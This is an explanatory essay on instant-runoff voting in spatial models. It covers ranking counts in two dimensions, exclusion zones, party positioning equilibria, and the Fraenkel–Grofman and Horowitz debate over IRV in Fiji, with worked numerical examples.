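A second dimension also weakens predictions about transfers. On a line, a voter's ranking of two parties changes at the midpoint between them. In a plane, it changes along the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them. Zaslavsky (2010) explains in *Perpendicular dissections of space* that these boundaries cut the plane into regions, each corresponding to one ranking.

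If three parties form a triangle, their three boundaries meet at the point equally far from all three parties. Three lines through one point make six regions, so all six rankings can occur. If the parties stand in a straight line, the boundaries are parallel and make only four regions, so only the four single-peaked rankings can occur.

Four parties have six boundaries. Six lines can divide a plane into as many as 22 regions, but the three boundaries between any three parties meet at a single point, and each such point reduces the number of regions by one. There are four ways to choose three parties, so at most 18 of the 24 rankings can occur.

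The general formula uses Stirling numbers of the first kind. Let s(n, k) be the number of permutations of n objects that have exactly k cycles. With n parties in D dimensions, the largest possible number of rankings is

s(n, n) + s(n, n − 1) + … + s(n, n − D).

For four parties the terms are 1, 6, 11 and 6, which gives 7 rankings in one dimension, 18 in two and 24 in three. Bennett and Hays published the formula in 1960, as Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022) note in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms*. *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) credits it to a 1977 paper by Good and Tideman. Zaslavsky found an oversight in their argument and confirmed the formula with a different proof.

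| Parties | All rankings | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 46 | 96 |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 101 | 326 |

The restriction on voters' rankings disappears when n parties are placed in n − 1 dimensions. Kamiya, Takemura and Terao (2010), in *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one*, show that with n − 2 dimensions, exactly (n − 1)! rankings are impossible unless the parties' positions line up in some special way. For four parties in a plane, this means 6 of the 24 rankings are impossible.

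A second dimension also changes the last-place test. On an axis, only two parties can appear last in voters' rankings. In a plane with straight-line distance, any number can. If the parties stand on a circle, for example, a voter directly opposite a party ranks it last. City-block distance limits the number to four, according to Escoffier and colleagues, but with four parties it allows 19 rankings, one more than straight-line distance does.

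A two-dimensional model of three parties therefore allows every transfer. Whether off-axis ballots appear depends on where the voters are. For example, suppose voters are spread evenly over the unit square, with Left at (0.1, 0.5), Right at (0.9, 0.5), and Middle directly above the midpoint between them. Nobody ranks Middle last until it is about 0.14 above the line joining Left and Right, because until then the point where the three boundaries meet is outside the square. Beyond that distance, the off-axis ballots increase quickly.

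| Middle's distance from the line | Voters who rank Middle last | Right's supporters who rank Left second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 33% |

If Right dropped out, a forecast based on the axis would send all its votes to Middle. In the last row Middle would get only two-thirds of them. That would still have been enough in the earlier example where Center trailed Left by 40 to 35 and needed just over 60% of Right's votes, but the margin would be far smaller than the forecast implied. (With voters spread this evenly, Middle itself has the fewest first preferences in the last three rows, so Right's second preferences would matter only if more voters lived near Middle.)

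Elkind and colleagues point out that a spatial model with n dimensions can fit any set of rankings from n voters, since each voter can have a separate axis. Calling an electorate "spatial" is therefore informative only if the number of dimensions is small.

Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025), in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, report that at least 91.5% of the elections in PrefLib, a public collection of ranking data, cannot be represented exactly with voters and candidates as points in a plane. The test is very strict, since a single ballot can make an election fail. A plane might still describe nearly all the voters in many of those elections.

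### A shape that keeps a zone

Exclusion zones can also exist in two dimensions, and Tomlinson and colleagues construct an example. They start with a strip 8 units long and 0.1 units high. On top of its left end they place a right triangle with two sides of length 2, and below its right end a smaller one with two sides of length 1. Voters are spread evenly over the shape and measure city-block distance. The large triangle has an area of 2 out of a total of 3.3, so it contains 61% of the voters.

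The exclusion zone is everything except the right-hand end, where the horizontal position minus the vertical position is more than 6. That end contains about 21% of the voters. When only one candidate from inside the zone is left in the count, every voter in the large triangle prefers that candidate to any candidate outside the zone, so the candidate has a majority and wins.

This requires city-block distance. For a voter above and to the left of all the candidates, the distance to a candidate is the candidate's horizontal position minus its vertical position, plus a constant. Everyone in the large triangle therefore ranks the candidates on the rest of the shape in the same order, so the majority chooses among those candidates as if the shape had only one dimension.

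Tomlinson and colleagues interpret the shape as a society that is polarized on one issue and mostly moderate on another, with the two camps leaning in opposite directions on the second issue. IRV can't elect someone from the extreme end of the smaller camp if any candidate from the zone runs. This guarantee is much less appealing than the one on the line, because the zone includes all of the larger camp, even its most extreme positions. The guarantee therefore protects a cohesive majority and does not specifically protect moderates.

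The construction doesn't seem to work with straight-line distance. Two candidates close together on either side of the zone's edge can be placed so that the boundary between their supporters runs through the middle of the large camp, which then no longer votes as a bloc. It is still unknown whether any connected space with two or more dimensions has an exclusion zone under straight-line distance. A space in separate pieces can have one. If a large group of voters and a small one are very far apart, only candidates in the large group can win.

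Zones are also common when distance means the number of links between people in a social network. Tomlinson and colleagues used friendship data from 56 middle schools in New Jersey and assumed that each student votes for the candidate the fewest friendship links away. They looked for approximate zones, where someone from the zone wins at least 99% of the time when a randomly chosen field of candidates includes anyone from it. They found probable zones smaller than the whole school in 33 networks and showed that the other 23 have no exact ones. On average, the 33 zones contained 95% of the students and excluded mostly those at the fringes of the network.

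### Possible winners and likely winners

The theorem about the square is a worst-case result: for every proposed exclusion zone, there is a counterexample. These counterexamples can be highly specific, as the chain above shows, and the theorem does not give the probability that a real field of candidates will resemble one. The earlier odds of an extremist winning on the line relied on the exclusion zone, so the frequency on a square has to be estimated by simulation.

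A weaker guarantee still holds on the square. Under straight-line distance, the candidate nearer the center wins the final round, so the candidate furthest from the center can never win outright. Plurality can elect that candidate. If the four candidates from the earlier example, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, stood on the horizontal line through the center, plurality would again elect the one at 0.85, who is the furthest from the center.

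The theorem also doesn't distinguish between a winner just outside a zone and one in a corner. The difference matters to voters, since on a square they are on average twice as far from a corner as from the center. Metric distortion measures this kind of harm by comparing the voters' total distance from the winner with their total distance from the best available candidate. But as Tomlinson and colleagues note, distortion is also a worst-case measure, so it doesn't show how often bad outcomes happen either.

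Finally, the result assumes that voters are spread evenly, but real electorates may cluster. In the five-candidate example, the center candidate is eliminated first because the small square around it contains only 16% of the voters. If a modest concentration of voters in the middle raised that share above 20%, at least one of the four rivals would have fewer votes than the center candidate, which would then survive the first round. The rivals could respond by moving closer to the center.

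## Parties that choose their positions

A candidate squeezed from both sides can respond by moving, and so can its rivals. Reformers often argue that IRV will draw parties toward the center, because each party needs second preferences from other parties' voters. The theorems above assume fixed positions, so they can't settle whether this is true.

### Two parties and the median

The standard model of how parties choose their positions comes from Harold Hotelling, who wrote about competing shops in 1929, and Anthony Downs, who applied it to parties in 1957. Two candidates each pick a position on a line, every voter backs the nearer one, and the candidates care only about winning. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.6. The midpoint is 0.45, so the candidate at 0.6 wins 55 to 45. If the other candidate moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the midpoint becomes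 0.55 and that candidate wins 55 to 45 instead.

An equilibrium is a set of positions in which no candidate can do better by moving alone. *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* (Osborne, 1995) gives a short proof that the only equilibrium has both candidates at the median. A candidate can always tie by copying the other, so neither loses in equilibrium. If they tie anywhere except at the median, either can win outright by moving to the median.

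With two candidates, IRV and plurality are the same rule, so the result covers both. It also holds for candidates who care about policy, if their ideal policies lie on opposite sides of the median and they know where the voters are. The result is less robust when voters can abstain. As Osborne notes, a candidate who moves toward a rival may lose supporters who no longer see enough difference to bother voting. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) finds that a cost of voting alone is enough to prevent convergence.

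### Adding a third party

If three candidates all stand at 0.5, each gets a third of the vote. Under plurality, one of them can move to 0.51 and take everyone to the right of 0.505, which is 49.5% of voters. The two who stayed get 25.25% each. Moving wins the election, so the three can't all stay at the median.

Three candidates on a line who each want as many votes as possible never reach an equilibrium, according to *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line* (2024), even if they start spread out. From 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the outer candidates gain votes by moving inward. Once they reach 0.45 and 0.55, the center candidate has only 5% of the vote and can get 44.5% by jumping to 0.44. Osborne thinks vote-seeking is the wrong assumption, because a candidate who gains votes by moving may help a third candidate even more and lose. But he finds the same instability,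 for almost any distribution of voters, when three or more candidates care about winning and would rather stay out than lose.

IRV changes the first of these examples. If one of three candidates moves from 0.5 to 0.51, nobody has a majority of first preferences. The two who stayed tie for last, so one is eliminated by lot, and the other receives its votes and wins 50.5 to 49.5. The same happens with any number of candidates, because a majority prefers the median to any other single position and the votes of the candidates who stay there transfer to the last of them. Under IRV, it is therefore an equilibrium for every candidate to stand at the median. *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule* (Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak, 2015) states this result, and *Many-Candidate Nash Equilibria for Elections Involving Random Selection* (Rosenthal,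 2017) proves similar ones for several models with eliminations and runoffs.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the reformers' claim, but the equilibrium is fragile, because a single candidate away from the median gives the others a reason to leave it. If one of the three stands at 0.6, out of conviction or by mistake, the two at the median each have an even chance of winning. If one of them then moves to 0.41, the first preferences are 45.5% for that candidate, 9.5% for the one still at the median and 45% for the one at 0.6. The median candidate drops out, and the candidate at 0.41 wins with 50.5%. The median candidate could have won in the same way by moving to 0.405, just outside the winner.

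### Cox on the pull of the center

Cox (1990), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, placed parties on a line and asked how far the two-party result extends to other electoral systems. He distinguished systems that mostly draw parties toward the center from those that mostly push them away from it. For example, giving each voter more votes generally pulls parties inward, while electing more members per district pushes them outward.

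Myerson (1999) explains the reasoning in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* using a simpler model with only two policies, Left and Right. Cox's threshold is the largest group of voters that all the candidates can safely ignore. Suppose K candidates all favor Right and one switches to Left. That candidate gets every Left voter's vote, while the other K − 1 divide the rest. Under plurality, the candidate gains by switching if Left voters make up more than 1/K of the electorate, or 20% with five candidates. Because plurality gives no credit for rising from last to second in a voter's ranking, candidates benefit from being the favorite of a small group.

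Under IRV, the threshold in Myerson's test is one half. When a Right candidate is eliminated, their votes transfer to the remaining Right candidates, so the lone Left candidate needs a majority to win. By this measure, IRV is much better than plurality at making candidates appeal broadly. But a model with two policies has no middle position, so a center squeeze can't occur in it.

### Who decides to run

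Dellis and colleagues assume that politicians can't change position. Voters know what each one would do in office, so the only strategic choice is whether to run. Running has a cost, and potential candidates care about which policy wins. Their positions are at three points on a line: the median and one point on each side, equally far from it.

In this model at most two candidates run, and a polarized race between Left and Right lasts only if no moderate wants to enter. Suppose a moderate would get 32% of first preferences, against 30% for Left and 38% for Right. Under plurality the moderate would lose to Right and so has no reason to run. Under IRV, Left is eliminated, its votes transfer to the moderate, and the moderate wins 62 to 38. If the cost of running is low enough, the moderate enters, and the polarized race is no longer an equilibrium.

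The example depends on voters being unevenly split between left and right. If Left and Right would each get 34%, a moderate with 32% loses under both rules. In a symmetric electorate, a moderate who overtakes one outer candidate overtakes both, so IRV and plurality allow essentially the same polarization. With evenly spread voters, the two candidates can stand almost as far out as 1/6 and 5/6, the edges of IRV's exclusion zone on the line, before a moderate could beat them. Dellis and colleagues conclude that IRV never supports more polarization than plurality, and that whether it supports less is an empirical question about the electorate.

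Their proof requires a one-dimensional model because it relies on the moderate beating either opponent head-to-head. They say the result extends to four possible positions, and to five under extra conditions.

Candidates who can choose their platforms don't necessarily converge either. *Politics Transformed?* (Buisseret and Prato 2022) describes a one-dimensional model by Steven Callander in which IRV has a range of equilibria. In some, all the candidates are at the median, and in others two candidates stand well apart, though not so far that a centrist could enter and win. The model doesn't predict which will occur.

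### Loyal supporters and undecided voters

Buisseret and Prato account for parties' need to get their own supporters to vote, which these models leave out. In their model, three candidates compete. C has the largest base, but a majority of voters prefer both A and B to C. A and B each choose between exciting their own base and appealing to the moderates, whose preference between A and B is uncertain. Voters stay home if no candidate appeals to them enough, and they rank a second candidate only if that candidate also appeals to them enough.

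Under plurality, A and B both have to overtake C. Each does best by targeting its own base or the moderates, whichever group is larger.

Under IRV, A can win without leading on first preferences. Suppose C has 45 votes, A has 30 and B has 25. B is eliminated, and none of its voters prefer C to A. A trails C by 15 votes, so A wins if more than 60% of B's voters have ranked A. To receive those votes, A must first finish ahead of B. The best way to do that may be to excite A's base, if that base is much larger than B's, party loyalty is strong and many voters are reluctant to turn out. IRV can therefore lead A to adopt a more extreme platform than it would under plurality.

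B, by contrast, has fewer loyal supporters, so it needs moderates as well as second preferences from A's base. Its incentive to moderate is always stronger under IRV. Switching to IRV can therefore move one party toward the center and another away from it. In another version of the work, *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting*, Buisseret and Prato also find that IRV can make a candidate who would lose every two-way contest more likely to win.

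This model has one policy dimension and three possible platforms. But its voters also like A or B for reasons unrelated to the platforms, and Buisseret and Prato suggest that this loyalty could represent a fixed position on another issue. The model is therefore only partly one-dimensional. Parties can also seek vote transfers without changing their platforms, by agreeing to recommend each other, as Fijian parties did, but none of these models includes such deals.

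### Simulated candidates

In one set of computer simulations, five candidates started at different points on a line along which voters' views followed a bell curve. Each candidate moved in three rounds, weighing its chance of winning against the distance from its original views. Under IRV, the candidates avoided the center, and the winners clustered on either side of it.

The simulations then ran both IRV and a method that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one on the same 1,000 sets of voters and starting candidates. The IRV winner was at least as close to the average voter as the other method's winner in only two cases. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, likewise found signs in simulations that candidates who want to win do not converge on the median under IRV, plurality or a two-round runoff.

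The candidates avoid the center because a rival on each side can take enough first-choice votes to eliminate whoever stands there. With a bell-shaped electorate, rivals at the 20th and 80th percentiles leave a candidate at the median with less than a third of the vote. A fourth candidate further out could save the median candidate by taking votes from one of those rivals, but in the simulations such candidates usually copied the rival's position.

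These results are compatible with the equilibrium at the median. The simulated candidates started apart and were penalized for moving far, so they were unlikely to all reach the center together. That seems closer to how real parties behave. The figure of two in 1,000 is less reliable than the general pattern because it depends on how far candidates could move and how large the penalty was. The simulations used one dimension, but a center candidate can also be squeezed in two dimensions.

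### Two issues and three voters

With two issues, even when only two parties compete, there is usually no pair of positions at which neither party can gain by moving. Suppose three voters are choosing how much to spend on schools and hospitals, in millions. Ann wants 10 for each, Ben wants 20 for schools and 10 for hospitals, and Cat wants 10 for schools and 20 for hospitals. Each prefers the platform with the shortest straight-line distance to their own position.

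| Platform | Schools | Hospitals | Distance from Ann | Distance from Ben | Distance from Cat | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 13 | 13 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | X |
| X | 16 | 16 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Y |
| Y | 16 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Z |
| Z | 24 | 13 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | W |

Ben and Cat prefer X to W, Ann and Ben prefer Y to X, and Ben and Cat prefer Z to Y. Three majority votes have led from W, a compromise, to Z, a platform that spends more on schools than anyone wants. Ann and Cat prefer W to Z, so the cycle can start again.

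No other platform would do better. If a platform is not on the straight line through Ann's and Ben's positions, the closest point on that line is nearer to both of them, so it beats the platform 2 to 1. The same is true of the lines through the other two pairs. No platform can be on all three lines, so every platform loses to some other platform.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that only a special arrangement of voters avoids this. With an odd number of voters, one voter must be exactly at the unbeatable platform, and the others must form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it. For example, one voter could be at (10, 10) and four others at (5, 10), (15, 10), (10, 5) and (10, 15). Any alternative to (10, 10) attracts at most one voter from each opposite pair, so it loses by at least 3 to 2. But if the voter at (15, 10) moves to (15, 12), the platform (9.8, 10.8) beats (10,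 10) by 3 to 2.

For a large electorate, the equivalent condition for an unbeatable platform is that every line through it divides the voters in half. The center of a square meets this condition if voters are spread evenly across the square, but real electorates have no reason to be so symmetric. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that if voters judge by distance and no platform is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from any platform to any other, no matter how far the final platform is from the voters.

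### What carries over to IRV

With two parties, IRV is majority rule, so these results apply fully. Plott's condition also determines whether a larger field of parties can share one platform in equilibrium. If a majority prefers some other platform, a party that moves there gets more than half of first preferences and wins immediately. If no such platform exists, no party gains by moving. On a line, no majority ever prefers another platform to the median, but in a plane, a majority can usually find a platform it prefers to any given one. The equilibrium behind the reformers' claim therefore requires either one dimension or a very unusual electorate.

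McKelvey's chain compares two platforms at a time, so it doesn't carry over to IRV once the parties are spread out. Suppose 36 voters share Ann's position, 34 share Ben's and 30 share Cat's, and all four platforms in the table compete under IRV. W gets 36 first preferences, Z 34, X 30 and Y none. Y is eliminated first, then X, and W beats Z 66 to 34. Voters prefer X to W by 64 to 36, but X is eliminated before the two are compared head to head.

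Eliminations might therefore make some arrangements stable under IRV that wouldn't be stable under pure majority rule, since a platform that could beat the winner may not survive the early rounds. They might also give parties new reasons to move. The models above don't show how often either happens with three or more parties and two issues. Dellis and colleagues leave a multidimensional version of their model to future work.

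### Uncertainty, loyalty and quality

One reply is that real parties don't change position endlessly, so the instability must come from assuming too much precision. The three-voter cycle works because a tiny change of platform switches a whole vote. If parties know only the probabilities of how people will vote, a small move changes their expected support by a small amount. Osborne reports that under some conditions this restores an equilibrium with several issues, at least for two candidates. He also reports the objection that many of these models assume the probabilities without deriving them from voters' reasons for choosing.

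Candidates can also settle at a stable position other than the median. Osborne describes a one-dimensional model by John Ledyard in which voters are uncertain and voting takes effort. The two candidates still converge, but if voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from a candidate, the candidates converge on the mean position.

Party loyalty can also help produce an equilibrium. In a model with loyal supporters and uncertain moderates, Buisseret and Prato find that plurality and IRV each have a single equilibrium, except in borderline cases. But they allow only three platforms on one line, and C's position is fixed. Strong loyalty can also draw A away from the center in their model.

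To test the argument from candidate quality, suppose all three voters consider the candidate at W more competent, and this is worth one unit of distance. To win both Ben and Cat, a rival would need to be within 6.6 of each, but they are 14.1 apart. To win both Ann and Ben, it would need to be within 3.2 of Ann and 6.6 of Ben, but they are 10 apart. For the same reason, it cannot win both Ann and Cat. No rival can beat W, so a small advantage in quality is enough to end the cycle.

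Under IRV, the same advantage may not protect a candidate from two rivals. Suppose voters are again spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1, with candidates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the middle candidate has a quality advantage worth 0.1 units of distance. That candidate would beat either rival 65 to 35 head to head. But the first preferences are 35%, 30% and 35%, so the best candidate is still eliminated first, even at the median.

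## The Fiji model: four parties on an ethnic axis

In 1997 Fiji adopted IRV for its parliamentary elections. Its two main ethnic groups are indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors the British brought from India to work on plantations. Reformers hoped that IRV would reward politicians who could win votes from both groups, a theory that came largely from the political scientist Donald Horowitz. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman later argued that Horowitz was implicitly placing all the parties on one ethnic axis, and that IRV can elect a radical even when the parties do fit on one axis. Their exchange with Horowitz ran from 2004 to 2007 and was partly about arithmetic and partly about how voters in divided societies rank parties.

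### Horowitz's case for IRV

If 60% of voters belong to one ethnic group and 40% to another, and everyone votes for a party of their own group, the same group wins every election. Horowitz (1997), in *Electoral Systems in Divided Societies*, argued that politicians need a selfish reason to compromise and that urging them to do so won't solve this problem. His remedy, "vote pooling", makes candidates depend partly on votes from outside their own group. He thought coalitions formed after an election don't have this effect, because the parties pool only their seats and never had to appeal to each other's voters.

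In Horowitz's main example, group A has 80% of the population and divides its support equally between two parties, while group B has 20% and a single party. Neither A party can reach a majority without second preferences from B's voters, so at least one has a reason to treat group B better. Horowitz also imagined the bargaining in Sri Lanka, which elects its president by a shortened form of IRV. A Sinhalese candidate with 40% of first preferences asks a Tamil candidate with 10 to 12% to recommend him to Tamil voters, and has to offer policy concessions in return. A second Sinhalese candidate, with 35%, then attacks the concessions and picks up hard-line votes, which limits how much the first candidate can concede.

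For vote pooling to work, Horowitz wanted enough parties that none could govern alone, constituencies that mixed the two groups, and an electoral rule that gave parties an incentive to pool votes. He called IRV "perfectly apt for this purpose in Fiji".

### Mild and severe rankings

Fraenkel and Grofman (2004), in *A Neo-Downsian Model of the Alternative Vote*, reduced Fiji's politics to four parties, ordered along an ethnic axis: radical Indo-Fijian (rI), moderate Indo-Fijian (mI), moderate Fijian (mF) and radical Fijian (rF). This axis is a fair starting point for testing Horowitz's theory, because Horowitz (2014) says that both his own school and its main rival, which wants to guarantee each group a share of power, assume ethnically based parties.

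Eight rankings fit the axis. A severe ranking puts both parties of the voter's own group first, and a mild ranking puts both moderate parties first. (Fraenkel and Grofman called severe rankings "pure" in 2004 and switched to "severe" in their 2007 reply to Horowitz.)

| First choice | Severe ranking | Mild rankings |
|---|---|---|
| rI | rI, mI, mF, rF | none |
| mI | mI, rI, mF, rF | mI, mF, rI, rF or mI, mF, rF, rI |
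| mF | mF, rF, mI, rI | mF, mI, rF, rI or mF, mI, rI, rF |
| rF | rF, mF, mI, rI | none |

Supporters of a radical party have only one possible ranking, so the dispute over mild and severe rankings concerns only people who vote for moderates.

### A radical winner with every ballot on the axis

In Fraenkel and Grofman's first example, 60 of 100 voters are Fijian. The first preferences are 40 for mF, 20 for rF, 30 for mI and 10 for rI. Both radical parties drop out, and mF beats mI 60 to 40.

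Their second example, Case 2, swaps the votes of the two Fijian parties. Every ranking is severe.

| Case 2 | rF | mF | mI | rI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| After rI drops out | 40 | 20 | 40 | – |
| After mF drops out | 60 | – | 40 | – |

The radical Fijian party (rF) wins, although mF is the median party and would beat either rF or mI 60 to 40 in a two-way contest. This is a center squeeze on an ethnic axis. All 40 Indo-Fijian voters rank rF last, but this doesn't affect the result because mI stays in until the final count, so officials never count its supporters' lower preferences.

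In Horowitz's 80–20 example, the minority party drops out and its voters decide which majority party wins. In Case 2, the majority's own moderate party drops out instead. With severe rankings, votes leave a group only after both of its parties have been eliminated, so the minority behaves like a single party and the count is a contest among rF, mF and the minority. If mF is the smallest, its votes go to rF, which then has the votes of the whole Fijian majority. If rF is the smallest, its votes go to mF. If the minority is the smallest, its votes also go to mF, because every minority voter prefers mF to rF. So unless rF has a majority of first preferences, mF wins whenever it isn't the smallest of the three.

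This gives the share of Fijian first preferences that mF must exceed in a constituency with a Fijian majority:

| Minority's share of voters | Share of Fijian first preferences mF must exceed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 10% | 44% |

The threshold rises again below 25% because rF can then win an outright majority more easily. In Horowitz's example the minority is the smallest bloc, so the more moderate A party wins 60 to 40 even if every ranking is severe. His example and Case 2 are both correct, and their results differ because the relative sizes of the blocs differ. Mixing the two groups in a constituency helps moderates most when the minority is about a quarter of the voters, and much less when the groups are nearly equal.

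If all the moderate parties' supporters have mild rankings, the two moderate parties pool their votes, and the three blocs become rI, the moderates and rF. A moderate then wins whenever the two moderate parties together have more than a third of first preferences and no radical party has a majority. With severe rankings, a moderate may lose even if the two moderate parties together have 65% of first preferences. For example, if rF has 31 votes, mF 29, mI 36 and rI 4, then rI drops out first, mF drops out next, and rF beats mI by 60 to 40.

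In Case 2, if mF's 20 supporters all ranked mI above rF, mI would beat rF by 60 to 40. The winner would be a moderate, as Horowitz wanted, but not the median party, since mF would beat mI head to head by the same margin.

### One changed ranking

Fraenkel and Grofman's Case 3 shows that a moderate can win even when most voters in both groups support radicals. The first preferences are 35 for rF, 25 for mF, 18 for mI and 22 for rI. The smallest party, mI, drops out first, and ten of its supporters rank rI second while eight rank mF second. That leaves mF one vote ahead of rI, so rI drops out next and all its votes go to mF, which beats rF 65 to 35.

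*The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote* (Fraenkel and Grofman, 2007) changed one of the eight rankings from mI, mF, rI, rF to mI, rI, mF, rF, which still fits the axis.

| Case 3 | rF | mF | mI | rI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | 35 | 25 | 18 | 22 |
| Original, after mI drops out | 35 | 33 | – | 32 |
| Original, final round | 35 | 65 | – | – |
| One ranking changed, after mI drops out | 35 | 32 | – | 33 |
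| One ranking changed, final round | 57 | – | – | 43 |

Now mF drops out. Of its 32 ballots, 22 go to rF and 10 to rI, so rF wins 57 to 43. The voter who changed their ballot moved the Indo-Fijian radicals up one place, and this made the Fijian radicals, whom that voter ranks last, win.

Horowitz had welcomed Case 3 because a moderate wins it. Fraenkel and Grofman replied that he had missed how fragile the win was. The one-vote margin proves little, since they chose numbers close to a tie and any rule has close elections. The size of the change is more telling, because the median party falls from 65% in the final round to third place, leaving two radicals in the final round.

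### When the median party must win

Fraenkel and Grofman also reported that the median party wins if all rankings fit the axis and each group's moderate party gets more first preferences than its radical party. They offered the proof on request instead of printing it, but Grofman and Feld's argument for a median candidate who leads on first preferences also works here.

Suppose Fijians are the majority and mF leads rF.

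1. The median party is mF, because rF has less than half of the Fijian vote and the two Indo-Fijian parties together have less than half of all votes.
2. No transfers can reach rF while mF is in the count, so mF stays ahead of it.
3. If rF drops out, its votes give mF a majority. Otherwise the final round is between the two Fijian parties, and mF is ahead.

Here mF needs to lead only rF. The proof never uses the lead of the Indo-Fijian moderates, so the condition can be weakened to require moderates to lead only within the majority group. Someone choosing an electoral system for a whole country would still want moderates to lead in both groups, because the majority group differs between constituencies.

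### Off-axis ballots and a fifth party

Off-axis ballots can make the second step fail. Suppose the first preferences are 29 for rF, 31 for mF, 28 for mI and 12 for rI. Moderates lead in both groups, and if every ballot fits the axis, mF beats mI 60 to 40. But suppose three of rI's twelve supporters rank rF second and the other nine rank mI second. After rI is eliminated, rF has 32 votes, mF 31 and mI 37. mF is now last and is eliminated next. If its supporters have severe rankings, their votes transfer to rF, which beats mI 63 to 37.

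The third step can fail as well. If all twelve rI votes go to mI, mI leads mF by 40 to 31, and rF drops out with 29. To win, mF then needs more than about 66% of rF's votes, or at least 20 of the 29. The axis predicts that mF will get all of them, but mI wins if eleven of rF's supporters prefer it to mF, the other Fijian party.

Fraenkel and Grofman suggest that off-axis ballots might appear because two parties of the same group compete for the same voters, so each may prefer an ally from the other group. They consider a pact between rI and mF against one between mI and rF. If supporters rank their party's ally second, all the rankings are off-axis. Take a constituency with 30 first preferences for mF, 25 for rF, 35 for rI and 10 for mI. First mI drops out and its votes go to rF, which overtakes mF by 35 to 30. Then mF drops out and its votes go to rI, so the Indo-Fijian radicals win 65 to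 35 in a constituency with a Fijian majority. Because of the pact, mF loses a seat that on-axis ballots would have guaranteed it.

A pact between the two moderate parties can also lead to ballots that do not fit the axis. If the moderates look likely to win together, the radicals' best chance may be to exchange preferences with each other, although they disagree about almost everything else. Voters are then also choosing between government and opposition, which is effectively a second dimension.

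Fraenkel and Grofman conclude that with some off-axis ballots, IRV's overall bias becomes "highly indeterminate". That conclusion is too strong for a single constituency, where the effect of those ballots depends on the margins. In their first example, mF leads rF by 40 to 20, and rI has only ten votes. Even if all ten transfer to rF, mF still leads, and it wins as long as the other ballots fit the axis.

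A fifth party can defeat the median party without any off-axis ballots. Suppose mF has 34 votes, rF 26, mI 30 and rI 10, so mF is certain to win if every ballot fits the axis. The Fijian moderates then split, and a new party, nF, stands between mF and rF and takes 16 of mF's votes.

- rI drops out, and mI rises to 40.
- nF is now last with 16. Eleven of its supporters rank mF second and five rank rF second, so rF leads mF by 31 to 29.
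- mF drops out. If its supporters prefer rF to mI, rF wins 60 to 40.

Moderate parties still have most of the first preferences in both groups, and mF is still the median party. But mF no longer leads rF in first preferences, and nothing now prevents nF's votes from transferring outward to the radicals. Fiji's real elections had more than four parties, and Fraenkel and Grofman present the model only as a heuristic.

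### Would voters and parties adapt?

Horowitz replied in 2004 and 2006. Fraenkel and Grofman answered him in 2007, and he replied again in the same issue of *Public Choice* with *Where have all the parties gone* (Horowitz, 2007).

One of his objections was that real voters would foresee the result of Case 2. In the example, the moderate Indo-Fijians "do nothing to prevent the victory of their extremist antagonist", even though they can see that mF will drop out and the Fijian radicals will win. Fraenkel and Grofman answered that strategic voting or mild rankings among moderates would make no difference. In their view, mF could avoid elimination only if supporters of rI ranked it second, which would be an off-axis vote.

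This is false with their own numbers. If eleven of mI's 30 supporters put mF first, mF starts with 31 votes and mI with 19. The ten votes from rI raise mI only to 29, so mI drops out and mF beats rF 60 to 40. All eleven changed ballots can fit the axis. Mild rankings among mF's supporters also defeat rF, by electing mI. The change that Fraenkel and Grofman allow is not enough by itself, because mF and mI tie at 30 if all ten rI supporters rank mF second.

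So Horowitz is right that adaptation could change the result, but Fraenkel and Grofman have good reasons to doubt that voters would adapt. The eleven voters would need a fairly accurate idea of everyone else's rankings. They would also have to abandon their own group's moderate party when it is ten points ahead of the party they are trying to help. Fraenkel and Grofman add that strategic voting can help moderates win under plurality too. In Case 2, this would also take only eleven voters. If all ten rI supporters and one mF supporter switched to mI, mI would beat rF 41 to 40.

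Parties can coordinate more easily than voters, and Horowitz's theory relies mainly on parties. Suppose mF and mI agree to recommend each other for second place. If their supporters comply, mI wins in Case 2. The Fijian moderates gain nothing there, but the same pact elects them in the mirror-image constituency, where Indo-Fijians are the 60% majority. A national deal could therefore benefit both parties, and every ballot would still fit the axis. The deal fails in Case 2 if more than half of mF's supporters still rank rF second, or if too many switch to rF in protest.

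Horowitz considered a matching coalition of the two groups' extremes unlikely in a severely divided society. This is plausible if a coalition means a shared program, but Fraenkel and Grofman reply that transfers don't require one. Where voters have to rank most or all of the candidates, opponents of a government can put its parties last, which helps whichever party they dislike slightly less. They argue that something like this happened in Fiji in 1999.

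### Do voters cross ethnic lines early?

Horowitz's most important reply was that severe rankings are "far more hard-line than the behavior of voters in divided societies". He said his theory assumes voters will give some second preferences to another group's parties before they run out of parties in their own. If he is right about this, the model mostly supports him, because moderates with mild supporters need only a third of first preferences between them.

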